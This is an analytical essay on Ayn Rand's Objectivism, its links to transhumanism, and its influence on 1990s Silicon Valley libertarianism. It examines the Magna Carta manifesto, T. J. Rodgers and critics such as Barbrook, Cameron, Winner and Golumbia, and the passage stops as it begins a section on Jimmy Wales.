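# Ayn Rand's Influence on Silicon Valley and the Links Between Objectivism and Transhumanism

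## Rand's philosophy and what transhumanists believe

Ayn Rand (1905–1982) was a Russian-born American novelist and philosopher whose books defend self-interest and present inventors and industrialists as moral heroes. She called her philosophy Objectivism. Transhumanism is the separate idea that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The two share some readers. Murnane's literary study *Ayn Rand and the Posthuman* (2018) names the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and the Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales among the entrepreneurs who count Rand as an inspiration. It also traces the principles of the Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, partly to her writings.

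### Rand's life and three of her stories

Rand grew up as Alissa Rosenbaum in a bourgeois Jewish family in St Petersburg and was twelve when the Russian Revolution broke out. She studied history at Petrograd State University, read much Nietzsche on her own, and in 1925 got permission to visit relatives in the United States, intending not to return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), she met the director Cecil B. DeMille by chance on her second day in Hollywood, which led to work as a script reader and later as a screenwriter. She published her first novel, *We the Living*, in 1936 and the novella *Anthem* in 1938. Many publishers rejected *The Fountainhead* (1943), but it became a best-seller by word of mouth. *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) was her last work of fiction. By 1958 she and the psychologist Nathaniel Branden had formed an official Objectivist movement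 with its own journals and lecture courses, and she wrote and lectured on philosophy until her death.

Rand's books have sold more than 30 million copies, according to Murnane, though that figure includes copies the Ayn Rand Institute buys in bulk for schools (four million by 2018). Academic philosophers mostly ignored her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to her contemptuous tone and partly to her failure to answer possible objections. Sciabarra (2026), in *The Russian Radical Eludes Ayn Rand’s Critics*, writes that this changed in the mid-to-late 1990s. The *Journal of Ayn Rand Studies*, which Sciabarra helped to found, published 422 articles between 1999 and 2023.

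Most readers met Rand's ideas through her fiction, and technologists tend to cite particular scenes from it. *Anthem* is set in a future society that has lost the word "I" and most of its technology. The narrator, a street sweeper named Equality 7-2521, experiments in secret in an abandoned tunnel. He rediscovers electricity after seeing a dead frog's leg jerk on a copper wire, and eventually builds a glass box in which a wire glows. He takes the box to the World Council of Scholars, who sit beneath a painting of the twenty men who invented the candle. He offers the scholars the light as a gift and asks only to work with them.

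In Project Gutenberg's *Anthem*, the scholars run to the wall in terror and then condemn Equality. They object on philosophical grounds ("What is not thought by all men cannot be true") and administrative ones. The box would ruin the Department of Candles, they say, and the councils took fifty years to approve the candle and cannot change their plans again so soon. Equality flees to the forest, renames himself Prometheus and resolves to start civilisation over. Readers can easily see the scene as a parable about regulators who protect an existing trade from a better one.

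Howard Roark, the architect in *The Fountainhead*, designs the Cortlandt government housing project for another architect, Peter Keating, on condition that it is built exactly as he drew it. The agency alters the design. Neither man can sue the government, so Roark dynamites the half-built project and defends himself at his trial. His courtroom speech, which also appears on its own as *The Soul of an Individualist*, begins with the first men to make fire and the wheel, whom their neighbours "probably" killed for it. He moves on to the motor, the aeroplane, the power loom and anaesthesia, which people at first called foolish, impossible, vicious or sinful. Roark presents this history more as legend than as evidence, and uses it to contrast the creator, who deals with nature through his own mind, with the "second-hander", who lives through other people.

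Roark concludes from this contrast that only an individual can think and that no work "is ever done collectively, by a majority decision". He calls the creator a "Prime Mover", Rand's name for the rare person on whose mind she thinks production depends. He also argues that the poverty of Cortlandt's future tenants gave them no claim on his design, without which they could not have had that home. The jury agrees with him and, according to LitCharts' study guide *The Fountainhead*, acquits him before he has left the courtroom.

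*Atlas Shrugged* extends the conflict from one man's career to a whole economy. The United States is sliding into depression while the government tightens its control of industry. In a deserted factory, Dagny Taggart, who runs a transcontinental railway, and Hank Rearden, who has invented an alloy lighter and stronger than steel, find the remains of a motor powered by static electricity from the air. Meanwhile, the country's ablest people keep disappearing because the motor's inventor, John Galt, is persuading them to go on strike. Dagny crashes her plane in Colorado and finds the strikers in a hidden valley, Galt's Gulch, where they live by trade without any formal government. A judge is available to settle disputes, but none has ever arisen.

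Galt explains the strike to the nation in a three-hour radio speech, and the government collapses. In the closing scene the judge adds a clause to the Constitution to protect "the freedom of production and trade", and Galt announces that the strikers are going back to the world. The strikers meant their valley, Galt's Gulch, as a refuge for the length of the strike, not as a permanent new country. Rand did not offer it as a model of law either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the valley is in effect an anarchist society, and that in her essays Rand rejected anarchism as unworkable.

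*Atlas Shrugged* does not support the view that Rand admired the rich as such, since many of its villains are business people. Dagny's brother James, the president of the railway, gets an industry association to ban competition in Colorado. Wesley Mouch, Rearden's lobbyist in the capital, betrays his employer in return for a job running a government agency. Rand calls people who grow rich through political connections "the aristocracy of pull", and in the novel they far outnumber the honest producers, as she believed they did in life. Some critics, including the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, complained, though, that in her non-fiction she did not always recognise such people among real business leaders.

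### The four parts of Objectivism

Before *Atlas Shrugged* came out, a book salesman asked Rand to present the essence of her philosophy while standing on one foot. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Objectivism* reprints her answer, which was objective reality in metaphysics, reason in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), self-interest in ethics, and capitalism in politics.

Rand gave more detail in a newsletter column of August 1962. She held that facts are facts, whatever anyone feels, wishes or fears. Reason, which identifies and integrates what the senses provide, is the only source of knowledge, so she rejected faith and revelation. She also held that every person is an end in themselves, not a means to the ends of others, and that pursuing one's own happiness is one's highest moral purpose. The right political system, in her view, is laissez-faire capitalism, in which government only protects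 people from force and fraud and stays out of the economy as completely as out of religion.

Rand said she was "not primarily an advocate of capitalism, but of egoism", and not primarily of egoism but of reason. She thought the rest followed for anyone who applied reason consistently. She refused to be called a conservative and largely disowned the libertarian movement that drew on her work, because she thought political principles would fail without a philosophical base. By her own account, then, someone who shares only her view of government and markets accepts her conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

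### From the choice to live to the trader

Rand argues for self-interest in "The Objectivist Ethics", a 1961 lecture that she published in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (Rand, 1964). She starts by asking why anyone needs values. She defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep, so only a being that can act and has something at stake can have values. The most basic stake is existence, and only living things face it, because matter changes its form but does not vanish, while an organism that stops acting dies. Rand suggests that an immortal, indestructible robot could have no values. She concludes that an organism's life is the end that all its other goals serve, and the standard of what is good or bad for it.

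Rand argues that plants and animals pursue survival automatically, but people do not. Hunger makes a person want to eat, but learning how to grow food or which plants are poisonous takes thought, and people must choose to make that effort. Reason is therefore the human means of survival. Rand concludes that the good for a human being is whatever the survival of a rational being requires over a whole lifespan, which she calls "man's survival qua man". The two essentials are thinking and productive work, and the chief virtues are rationality, productiveness and pride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads her argument as a conditional: if you choose to live, you must value your own long-term survival as the ultimate end and morality as the means to it. The argument does not assume a duty to live.

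Philosophers have objected to nearly every step of this argument. The philosopher Eric Mack argued in 1984 that even if only living things can have values, a person might treat staying alive as a means to something else, such as the glory of God or the common good. Another objection concerns the choice to live. If people ought to make that choice, Rand's argument begins from an "ought" and not, as she believed, from a fact. If it is not a moral choice, morality does not apply to those who reject life, and she could not say that a suicide bomber does wrong.

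Another problem is what Rand means by "survival". Stalin and Mao ruled by terror and lived long lives, so staying alive does not seem to require virtue. Some sympathetic readers answer that Rand's real goal is a flourishing life, of which virtue is a part. This reading fits the novels, whose heroes risk their lives for what they value, but it weakens her claim to have derived morality from biological facts alone, because the goal already includes some morality.

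Rand concludes that because each life is an end in itself, a person should live for their own sake, "neither sacrificing himself to others nor sacrificing others to himself". By sacrifice she means giving up something one values for something one values less or not at all. She calls the doctrine that demands it altruism, which she distinguishes from kindness and generosity. By her definition, helping a friend one loves is not a sacrifice. She considers it proper to help a stranger in an emergency when the risk is small, and she calls people who would do nothing for a man or a dog hit by a car "psychopaths", but she denies that charity is a duty or a major virtue.

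The ban on sacrificing others needs its own defence, since egoists might be expected to sacrifice others whenever it benefits them. Rand replies that people who live by robbery or fraud survive only because their victims think and produce. Roark makes a similar point when he calls the ruler as dependent as the beggar. Rand adds that the interests of rational people do not conflict, provided that nobody wants what they have not earned. This is one of the less convincing parts of her system, because two equally qualified applicants for one job do seem to have conflicting interests, and a few predators among many honest producers may do very well. Rand has a better answer if respect for others is part of living rationally, and not only a means of survival.

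Rand rejected both kinds of sacrifice, which leaves exchange. The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Trader Principle* reproduces a passage from Galt's speech in which a trader "earns what he gets and does not give or take the undeserved". Each side judges its own benefit and may refuse. Rand also applied this principle to love and friendship, which she saw as esteem given in exchange for another person's virtues, although it is hard to see what a parent and an infant exchange on equal terms.

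Rand derives her politics from the same principle. She argues that physical force makes people act against their own judgement, so nobody may start using it, and government exists to retaliate against those who do. She counts fraud and breach of contract as indirect force, because they obtain something from a person without consent. Roark's use of dynamite in *The Fountainhead* fits awkwardly with this view. The agency did break an agreement, but Rand's later essays assign retaliation to the state and its courts, and in the novel the state is the offender.

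### A start-up under Rand's rules

Suppose two founders write scheduling software for dental clinics. Serving a clinic costs them $40 a month, they charge $100, and the clinic saves $300 in staff time. Each month, the founders gain $60 and the clinic gains $200. Rand would say the founders have nothing to apologise for and no debt to "give back". In her view, they may keep the money or turn a customer away, and they do no wrong to a slower competitor if their better product ruins it, because it never had a claim on the clinics' business.

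When sales slow, the founders show a new clinic a faked demonstration of a feature that does not exist, and the clinic signs. It has agreed to buy something it will never receive, so the founders have its money without its consent, and Rand would let the courts punish them. She would also deny that the trick was selfish in her sense, because people who deceive come to depend on the ignorance of those they fool. Even in his speech praising money in *Atlas Shrugged*, the copper magnate Francisco d'Anconia condemns money that comes from fraud, as the highlights in Econlib's *Francisco d'Anconia's Speech on Money* show.

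Now the founders hire a lobbyist instead. The legislature votes them a $2 million subsidy, or requires every clinic to use certified software and writes the standard to fit theirs. Nobody has lied, and the founders may believe that the product deserves support. By Rand's rule, they have still taken the unearned and joined what she called the "aristocracy of pull", because the taxpayers and clinics who pay cannot refuse.

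A contract to supply the police or the army is less clear-cut. Rand leaves policing and defence to the state, which presumably may buy tools for both. She would object if a firm won such a contract through connections, or if the state used the tools for anything but protecting rights.

### Closed and open Objectivism

Rand's followers disagree about whether anyone may revise these doctrines and still call the result Objectivism. Leonard Peikoff, her heir, holds that Objectivism is closed, meaning that it consists of the philosophical principles Rand set out and that anyone who rejects one of them is not an Objectivist. The Ayn Rand Institute promotes this view. The philosopher David Kelley, who founded the rival Atlas Society, holds that Objectivism is open to revision.

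The split grew out of a quarrel over whom Objectivists should associate with. According to Kelley's account in The Atlas Society's *Introduction to The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand*, the writer Peter Schwartz demanded that the movement ostracise those who spoke to libertarians. Kelley, who was one of them, replied that error is not the same as evil and that Objectivists might learn something from people they disagree with. He also mentioned in passing that Objectivism is not a closed system. Peikoff answered in May 1989 with an essay, *Fact and Value*, in which he called Kelley's paper "a repudiation of the fundamental principles of Objectivism".

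The passing remark became the main issue, and Kelley (2010) devotes a chapter to it in *Truth and Toleration in Objectivism*. In *The New Open Objectivism*, the Atlas Society has since accused Peikoff of breaking the closed rule by defending a new theory of induction as part of Objectivism, although the theory contained many ideas that Rand had never addressed.

The dispute affects any attempt to combine Rand's philosophy with support for human enhancement. On the closed view, a thinker who adds that support may be right but is no longer describing Objectivism. On the open view, the addition is a proposal that other Objectivists can debate.

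### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanists have no single author whose texts could settle such a dispute. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, the same year *Atlas Shrugged* was published. He used it for the idea that humanity could transcend its limits through science and technology. The current meaning developed from the late 1980s, when the philosopher Max More, co-founder of Extropianism, defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. A posthuman, in this sense, is a being whose capacities go well beyond those of present humans.

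Transhumanists want much longer or even indefinite life, greater intelligence, and new senses and abilities. The proposed methods include genetic engineering, implants and, more speculatively, moving a mind into a machine. Murnane describes an early experiment by the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, who in the early 2000s had 100 electrodes put into a nerve in his left arm. From New York, he used them to operate a robotic hand in Reading, England, over the internet. Most people see this kind of device as a possible treatment for those who have lost a limb, but Warwick's aim was transhumanist because he wanted to upgrade a healthy body.

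People with different politics share these aims. The World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded in 1998, called for enhancement technologies to be "widely available", and its officials worried about equal access across classes and borders. Other transhumanists were firm libertarians. Objectivism is a full philosophical system that covers everything from the nature of reality to the limits of government, whereas transhumanism is a position on what people should do with technology, and people with different moral views can adopt it.

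Posthumanism is a broader academic term than transhumanism, and the two are easily confused because writers on both use the word "posthuman". Posthumanists ask what a self is and where the human ends and the machine, the animal or the environment begins. Some of them stress kinship with animals. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles even counts a biologically unaltered person as posthuman, because technology has already changed how people think of themselves. A person can accept all of these views without wanting any enhancement.

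Murnane thinks that transhumanism has far more in common with Rand than the other branches of posthumanism do, and argues that her philosophy supports a posthuman future. The evidence includes real people who name Rand as an inspiration, as well as similarities between her writing and transhumanist ideas, as when Equality in *Anthem* calls his glowing wire a part of his body, "as a vein torn from us". Such similarities may be interesting as literary criticism, but they do not show that any engineer or transhumanist got an idea from Rand.

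### Three grades of influence

Even among people who read Rand, her influence may be slight or deep. A reader may only admire her, may also hold her doctrines, or may go further and act on them.

Founders who say they admire Rand usually do, but that doesn't show that they share her philosophy. They can take courage from Roark's stubbornness without accepting anything in "The Objectivist Ethics". Support for low taxes and light regulation is also weak evidence, because many people favour both for reasons they found in economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. People are more likely to share Rand's philosophy if they accept the ideas peculiar to her, above all her ethical claims that one's own life is one's highest value and that nobody owes a sacrifice to anyone or may demand one.

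Action is the hardest grade to show, because most of what Rand praises in business, such as building a good product and selling it at a profit, is what a founder would do anyway. Better evidence would be a decision in which someone gave something up and explained why at the time in Rand's terms. The two founders with the dental software would be acting on her ideas if they turned down their $2 million because the taxpayers had no chance to refuse, but they would be only admirers if they took the money and kept *Atlas Shrugged* on the office shelf. The grades also need not come in order. Someone might try to build a Galt's Gulch because the valley in the novel appealed to them, without ever having held Rand's philosophy.

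## Technology libertarianism in the 1990s and its first critics

Technology libertarianism, the belief that governments should leave technology and markets alone, became common in computing circles in the 1990s, as the internet opened to the public. Rand's part in it can be checked, because one of the period's main manifestos quotes her and one of its most outspoken industrialists drew on her ideas publicly.

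### The Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age

In August 1994 the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank close to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, circulated the manifesto *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). Its four co-authors were the technology analyst Esther Dyson, the economic writer George Gilder, President Reagan's former science adviser George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. They presented the text as a draft, with a software-style version number and a blank where they meant to put how many billions of dollars price controls had cost the cable companies, and asked readers to email improvements.

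Their argument rests on Toffler's theory that history comes in three waves, based on farming, industry and knowledge. They believe that mass production suited large bureaucracies and uniform rules, but that a knowledge economy is too complex for any central planner. They want the law to define private ownership of the radio spectrum, the cables and the knowledge that travels through them. They regard price regulation as close to confiscation, because it lets the government cut the value of what a firm owns. They are less protective of copyright and patents, and suggest that knowledge made to order for one customer may not need them.

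Dyson and colleagues accept price controls for a natural monopoly, which submits to them in return for an exclusive franchise. Once several firms can serve the same customers, they argue, the controls keep newcomers out and leave the incumbent with no reason to improve. They therefore want antitrust law to replace price and entry regulation in telecommunications as fast as possible. They also propose faster tax write-offs for computer equipment and letting cable and telephone companies combine their networks. They expect government to shrink by perhaps half, although they think the transition will take more government activity than at any time since the New Deal.

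Dyson and colleagues mention Rand once, in the manifesto's part on property. They call her a "libertarian icon", a label she would have disliked, and quote "The Property Status of the Airwaves", an article from her newsletter of April 1964. In the passage, Rand says government should define how property rights apply to a new field, as it had done with oil. It should identify those rights, "not create, invent, donate, or expropriate" them. The quotation supports one of the manifesto's central demands.

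Dyson and colleagues took a legal argument from Rand but not her ethics. The rest of their programme owes little to her and in places contradicts her, since she opposed antitrust law and defended patents and copyrights as property in the product of a mind. More fundamentally, they concede that state control of broadcasting or of entry into markets "might have made sense" in the industrial age but argue that it no longer does. Rand thought rights followed from the human need to act on one's own judgement, which new technology does not change. Gilder, one of the co-authors, was an especially unlikely follower of Rand, since his *Wealth and Poverty* (1981) had traced capitalism back to giving.

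### T. J. Rodgers on keeping away from Washington

In *It's All About Capitalism*, a profile for Wired, McCullagh (2000) writes that T. J. Rodgers, the engineer who co-founded the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, "often cites" Rand and the economist Milton Friedman. McCullagh also reports that Rodgers invited all Cypress employees to voluntary "Freedom Seminars" every fourth Friday, and describes a boardroom with almost no decoration except a reproduction of the Declaration of Independence.

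Rodgers set out his politics in a November 1998 speech, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published as *Why Silicon Valley Should Not Normalize Relations with Washington, D.C.* Silicon Valley's executives had recently raised $30 million to defeat Proposition 211, a California ballot measure that would have exposed their companies to more shareholder lawsuits. Some of them turned the campaign into a permanent lobbying group, TechNet. Rodgers (2000) had joined the campaign in self-defence but refused to let Cypress's share of the leftover money go to politicians. He argued that the federal government can only hand back what it has taken in tax, and that older industries will always be better at getting it. Worse, he thought, the habit of asking for it turns entrepreneurs into "statist businessmen", who compete by using the power of the state.

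He draws on Rand in two passages. He takes from her essay collection *Philosophy: Who Needs It* the estimate that wealth grew by 3 per cent a century before capitalism and by 300 per cent a century after it began. His own figure for the period since 1776 is 458 per cent, and he credits freedom with the difference. The figures show that growth sped up, but they can't separate the effect of freedom from that of other changes such as steam power. He also borrows from *Atlas Shrugged* the idea that a government whose only power is to punish criminals will pass so many laws that nobody can avoid breaking one. His example is the federal offence of carrying prescription pills across a state line in a pill box. In the novel, the speaker is a villain, the government scientist Floyd Ferris, who is explaining his own method.

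The statist businessman in the speech closely resembles Rand's "aristocracy of pull", but Rodgers credits the idea to an essay by the investor Theodore Forstmann. He comes closest to Rand when he complains that business people defend markets only on economic grounds. San Jose had adopted a minimum wage of $10.75 an hour, and the president of its chamber of commerce objected that it would do economic harm. Rodgers agreed, but thought the real wrong was that the law stopped two willing parties from trading, an argument close to her trader principle.

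A 2005 debate gives better evidence that Rodgers shared Rand's ethics. The magazine Reason held a forum on corporate responsibility, which the Los Angeles Times (2005) covered. John Mackey of Whole Foods argued that a company should treat charity and good treatment of customers as primary virtues, which also happen to help profits. Friedman replied that Mackey had the order backwards. Rodgers attacked Mackey's "subordination of his profession as a businessman to altruistic ideals". The phrase "altruistic ideals" uses altruism in Rand's sense, and a follower of Friedman would not need it to make the case against Mackey.

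Rodgers also acted on his views by lobbying against federal money for Sematech, a research consortium in his own industry, and testifying to Congress in favour of abolishing the Department of Commerce. Fried (1998), in *Silicon Valley Execs Slam 'Corporate Welfare'*, reported that executives of 79 Silicon Valley firms had signed a "Declaration of Independence" from subsidies, which Rodgers had attached to a paper on subsidies. He is probably the clearest case in the 1990s of a chip executive whose reading of Rand, beliefs and conduct were consistent with one another, though Friedman's economics would have led him to oppose the same subsidies.

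Objectivists at the time saw him as an exception. The Daily Objectivist's *Hero of the Day* compared him to one of Rand's characters and complained that others in Silicon Valley seldom defended the open market and had even supported the antitrust case against Microsoft. The industry did not follow his advice for long. Looking back ten years later, the libertarian blog Technology Liberation Front lamented in *The Sad State of Cyber Politics* (2010) that technology companies increasingly fought each other through regulation.

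### The Californian Ideology

The best-known criticism of this outlook came from London, in Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* (1995), first published in the magazine Mute. They set out to explain how hippies and free-market conservatives had come to share a politics by the 1990s, when the heirs of both sides were reading Wired. In a longer version, they recall that in 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies occupying People's Park in Berkeley, and one man was shot dead.

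According to Barbrook and Cameron, the two groups shared a distrust of the state and a belief that technology would bring freedom by itself. Few people felt any need to choose between the left-wing and right-wing versions of this belief. The left-wing version promised an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without censorship and communities would share information as a gift. The right-wing version promised an electronic marketplace, which Barbrook and Cameron illustrate by quoting the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age".

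Barbrook and Cameron also explain why the mixture appealed to programmers, engineers and designers. These people were well paid and largely controlled their own working day, but they worked on fixed-term contracts that might not be renewed. They had inherited the hippies' taste for independence and could not escape the market, so a belief in both suited them. Barbrook and Cameron thought this belief led them to ignore everyone else. The movement's hero, Thomas Jefferson, owned nearly 200 slaves, and poor neighbourhoods seemed likely to go without the new networks. As an alternative, they pointed to Minitel, the French online service, which gained its users after 1981 because the state telephone company gave away the terminals.

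Neither version of "The Californian Ideology" mentions Rand, even in the long bibliography. Barbrook and Cameron take their examples of heroic entrepreneurs in fiction from Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, and although they quote the Magna Carta several times, they leave out its quotation from her. It is a mistake to cite their essay as evidence of her influence.

Their evidence is also thinner than the essay's fame suggests. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that they wrote it to promote a new master's degree at the University of Westminster and were too busy to do research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, magazines and the internet. Those sources are enough to support a criticism of Wired and of the manifesto, but not to show what most programmers believed, still less that their contracts were the reason.

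### Winner and Borsook

The Magna Carta also provoked the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose 1997 essay *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* popularised the word "cyberlibertarianism". Winner found four elements in it: technological determinism, radical individualism, free-market economics, and a promise that harmonious, decentralised communities would result. These support one another, since anyone who thinks the change is inevitable has little reason to ask who is directing it. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010) reproduces a passage in which Winner raises the missing questions of "Who stands to gain and who will lose" and who gets to decide.

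Winner also objected that cyberlibertarians conflated the freedom of individuals with the freedom of very large companies. The manifesto supports his objection. Dyson and colleagues praise the young hacker who broke every rule, and a few pages later ask the government to let cable and telephone companies work together. They argue that this would benefit people of modest means, because cable already reached almost two-thirds of American households and could provide cheap two-way services. But this is a prediction about what the companies would do. If they raised prices or shut out rivals instead, the remedy would be antitrust law, and Dyson and colleagues admit that no sensible framework for the antitrust issues yet existed.

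Winner writes that cyberlibertarians often look to Rand for the philosophical basis of their individualism, and he sees her embattled heroes in their picture of the entrepreneur. This describes Rodgers well but fits the manifesto poorly, because Dyson and colleagues use Rand only on property law. In *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship*, Winner (2005) later stressed an American euphoria about technological advance that goes back to the founding of the republic.

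Paulina Borsook, a journalist who had written for Wired, knew the technology libertarians first hand. Her book *Cyberselfish* (2000) is about a culture more than a doctrine. It describes engineers who despise government, take its benefits for granted and give little to charity. In a talk of the same name at Yale, Borsook (2001) told law students that many of them had grown up with free markets as "the only and highest good". She distinguishes "gilders", named after George Gilder, who combine support for free markets with conservative morals, from "ravers", whose dislike of government comes from the counterculture and a wish to be left alone. Her Silicon Valley types also include the Extropians.

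Some of these people read Rand, but Borsook's case does not depend on her. The selfishness in Borsook's title is the ordinary kind, taking without giving back. An Objectivist could accept much of Borsook's description and reply that people who earn their money by trade owe nothing back. Her evidence is anecdotal, as a reporter's usually is, though it comes from the place she is writing about.

### The public-funding objection

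Barbrook and Cameron's most damaging argument was that the technology industry had historically relied on government support. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. For its first twenty years, the internet depended almost entirely on federal money, channeled through the military and the universities. California's high-tech firms had depended for decades on orders for missiles and electronics, and when Japanese competitors threatened American chip makers in the 1980s, the chip makers joined a state-sponsored consortium with "no ideological qualms". Critics have since made the same argument about the subsidies to Elon Musk's companies.

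Barbrook and Cameron argue that technical progress is at least partly a collective achievement, because each inventor builds on earlier work. They suspect that companies prefer to forget the public money because remembering it would justify higher taxes for health care, housing and schools.

Libertarians had a reply before the essay appeared. Dyson and colleagues argued in 1994 that personal computers had spread without any political coalition subsidising or planning them, and that computer networks had grown so fast because they were not bound by the rules for telephones and broadcasting. Software for getting online had cost $50 two years earlier and was now free. This is a good point about regulation, but it is hardly relevant to funding. A government can pay for a network without regulating it, and the National Science Foundation was paying for the internet's main backbone at the time.

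Rodgers answered that public money is mostly wasted. His best example is a programme to grow crystals of gallium arsenide, a fast semiconductor, aboard the space shuttle. The flights cost $150 million each, and the head of the largest commercial maker of gallium arsenide chips called the product "a solution looking for a problem". Cypress, by contrast, started with six founders and $3.5 million from six venture firms. Rodgers called the chip consortium Sematech the Valley's one lapse, and said the industry had given up the subsidy while hundreds of millions of dollars were still on offer. That partly answers the charge of hypocrisy. It doesn't account for the state's role in early computers and the internet, because the failure of other public projects doesn't show that these would have happened without the state.

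Private investors might have built these technologies anyway, perhaps later. This can't be tested, and Barbrook and Cameron's examples are weak evidence against it. They cite the £17,470 that the British government had spent on the Difference Engine by 1834, but its designer, Charles Babbage, never finished the machine. They also cite the German high command's refusal in 1941 to fund the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, but a wartime dictatorship is a poor test of what private investors would do. Barbrook also conceded to Schneider that it would have been very difficult to get Europe's national telephone monopolies to work together on a larger version of Minitel.

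An Objectivist can add that defence is a proper job of government, so a firm that sells the army a computer it needs is trading rather than taking a subsidy. This argument would cover the IBM machine and perhaps many of the weapons contracts, but not Sematech. Rand also thought that even taxes would be voluntary in a fully free society, so the compulsory taxes that funded all of this spending did not meet her standards.

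The history weakens Rand's picture of invention more than it weakens the case for light regulation. An economist can accept that the state paid for the early research and still want it to keep out of prices and market entry. Rand, however, links the creator's mind to freedom from the state. In *Atlas Shrugged*, the government's State Science Institute produces little apart from a weapon, and the great inventor withdraws from society. Real engineers did first-rate work on public money for decades, and hobbyists who gave their designs away helped to invent the personal computer. Rand could still argue, as Roark does at his trial, that each step came from an individual's mind, but that would be equally true in a government laboratory.

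### Other sources of the culture

Much of what people now attribute to Rand had other sources. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the scattered knowledge that prices convey. The manifesto's claim that modern society is too complex for central planning follows the same reasoning without naming him, as does Rodgers's denial that any elite can match the market's decisions. Hayek's argument rests on the limits of what anyone can know, not on Rand's belief in the exceptional abilities of a few people, so a reader can accept it and still find John Galt absurd. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, was even further from Rand. According to Barbrook and Cameron, he thought the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution were the same thing, and evolution has no equivalent of Rand's "prime movers", the exceptional individuals who she believed drive progress.

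Heinlein's science fiction also offered readers a heroic capitalist in D. D. Harriman, the businessman of *The Man Who Sold the Moon*. Barbrook and Cameron noticed that a timeline at the front of the book forecasts new frontiers and "a return to nineteenth-century economy". A programmer could therefore have come to dream of private rockets and small government without reading *Atlas Shrugged*.

Technology libertarianism took much of its style from the counterculture. Stewart Brand, who had been one of the drivers of the LSD-taking Merry Pranksters' bus, became a leading contributor to Wired. John Perry Barlow, who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead and had worked on a campaign for the conservative politician Dick Cheney, told governments to keep out of the internet in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace." *Silicon Politics*, published in Communications of the ACM, links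 the Valley's belief that technology and politics don't mix to an older American individualism, which gained appeal in the disillusioned 1970s.

Computers also influenced politics. Streeter's *That Deep Romantic Chasm* points out that policymakers came to treat the rapid spread of microcomputers and the internet as a model of what is good about markets. Some technologists may have become libertarians because their industry was booming, and only later looked for a philosopher who shared their views.

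Rand was a familiar name by the end of the decade. Paul Spinrad (2009), in *Ayn Rand: The Wired Interview*, recalls that Wired asked him in 1998 to compose a posthumous "interview" with her from her writing and spoken remarks. Three years later, the magazine Business 2.0 published an article by Christopher Hitchens on her popularity with technology executives. According to its subheading, quoted by Douglass (2001) in *Ayn Rand in Business 2.0*, the article would explain why "so many" of them had declared their allegiance. This is good evidence of her reputation, but it doesn't show how many executives had done so.

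### Golumbia and the critics' return

In his posthumous book *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), the digital culture scholar David Golumbia criticized the belief that digital technology is, or should be, beyond the control of democratic governments. Earlier critics had mostly written about people who were openly hostile to the state. Golumbia argued that many liberals and left-wing campaigners spread the same belief when they defended "internet freedom" or "openness", and that it served right-wing ends whatever they intended. On this account, people can spread the belief without reading Rand or accepting rational self-interest.

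The charge's breadth is also its weakness, because a campaigner against state surveillance and a company that opposes antitrust law may oppose government interference for unrelated reasons. Dan Carol had drawn a finer distinction in *Save the Wave*, an open letter about the Magna Carta. He welcomed the defence of privacy online and objected only when political thinking stopped there, which he called "Libertarian-Lite".

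Artificial intelligence has revived the arguments of the 1990s. *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025), from the University of Southern California, traces today's libertarian thinking about AI to that decade's hope that networks would dissolve outdated political structures. Barbrook sees the old mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs forming again around cryptocurrency and AI. He adds that phone apps had the same appeal a few years earlier, but developing them is now just another job.

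Mat Duggan is angrier in his 2026 essay *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism*, partly because he once thought Barlow's declaration was genius. He takes up Winner's analysis, calls the founding story about freedom "a lie", and holds the manifestos responsible for the technology monopolies that followed. That is too simple a judgment of the Magna Carta, which recommended that antitrust law take over as price controls ended. If weak enforcement let the monopolies grow, governments followed only the half of that advice that Rand would have preferred, which was to end price controls.

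Rodgers's advice now has influential opponents inside the industry. Stephens (2026), a technology investor, writes in *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together* that the next American century will require the two to govern together as well.

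## Jimmy Wales, Objectivism and Wikipedia

Jimmy Wales, the former options trader who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001, took far more from Rand than the technology libertarians of the 1990s did. Dyson and her co-authors borrowed one legal argument from Rand, and Rodgers could have reached most of his conclusions through Friedman. Wales called himself an Objectivist and spent years debating the foundations of Rand's ethics. He then helped to build an encyclopedia that is owned by a charity, written by unpaid contributors and free to read. He is therefore a useful example of how a sincere follower of Rand applies her ideas.

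### From a mailing list to an encyclopedia

Wales read *The Fountainhead* at about 20, while studying finance at Auburn University in Alabama. In 1989 he started an "Ayn Rand Philosophy Discussion List", which he moderated, according to an Atlantic Monthly profile quoted in *Objectivist Origins of Wikipedia* (skirchner, 2006). Larry Sanger, later Wikipedia's first organiser, remembers joining Wales's "Moderated Discussion of Objectivist Philosophy" list in about 1994. These may have been the same list under two names.

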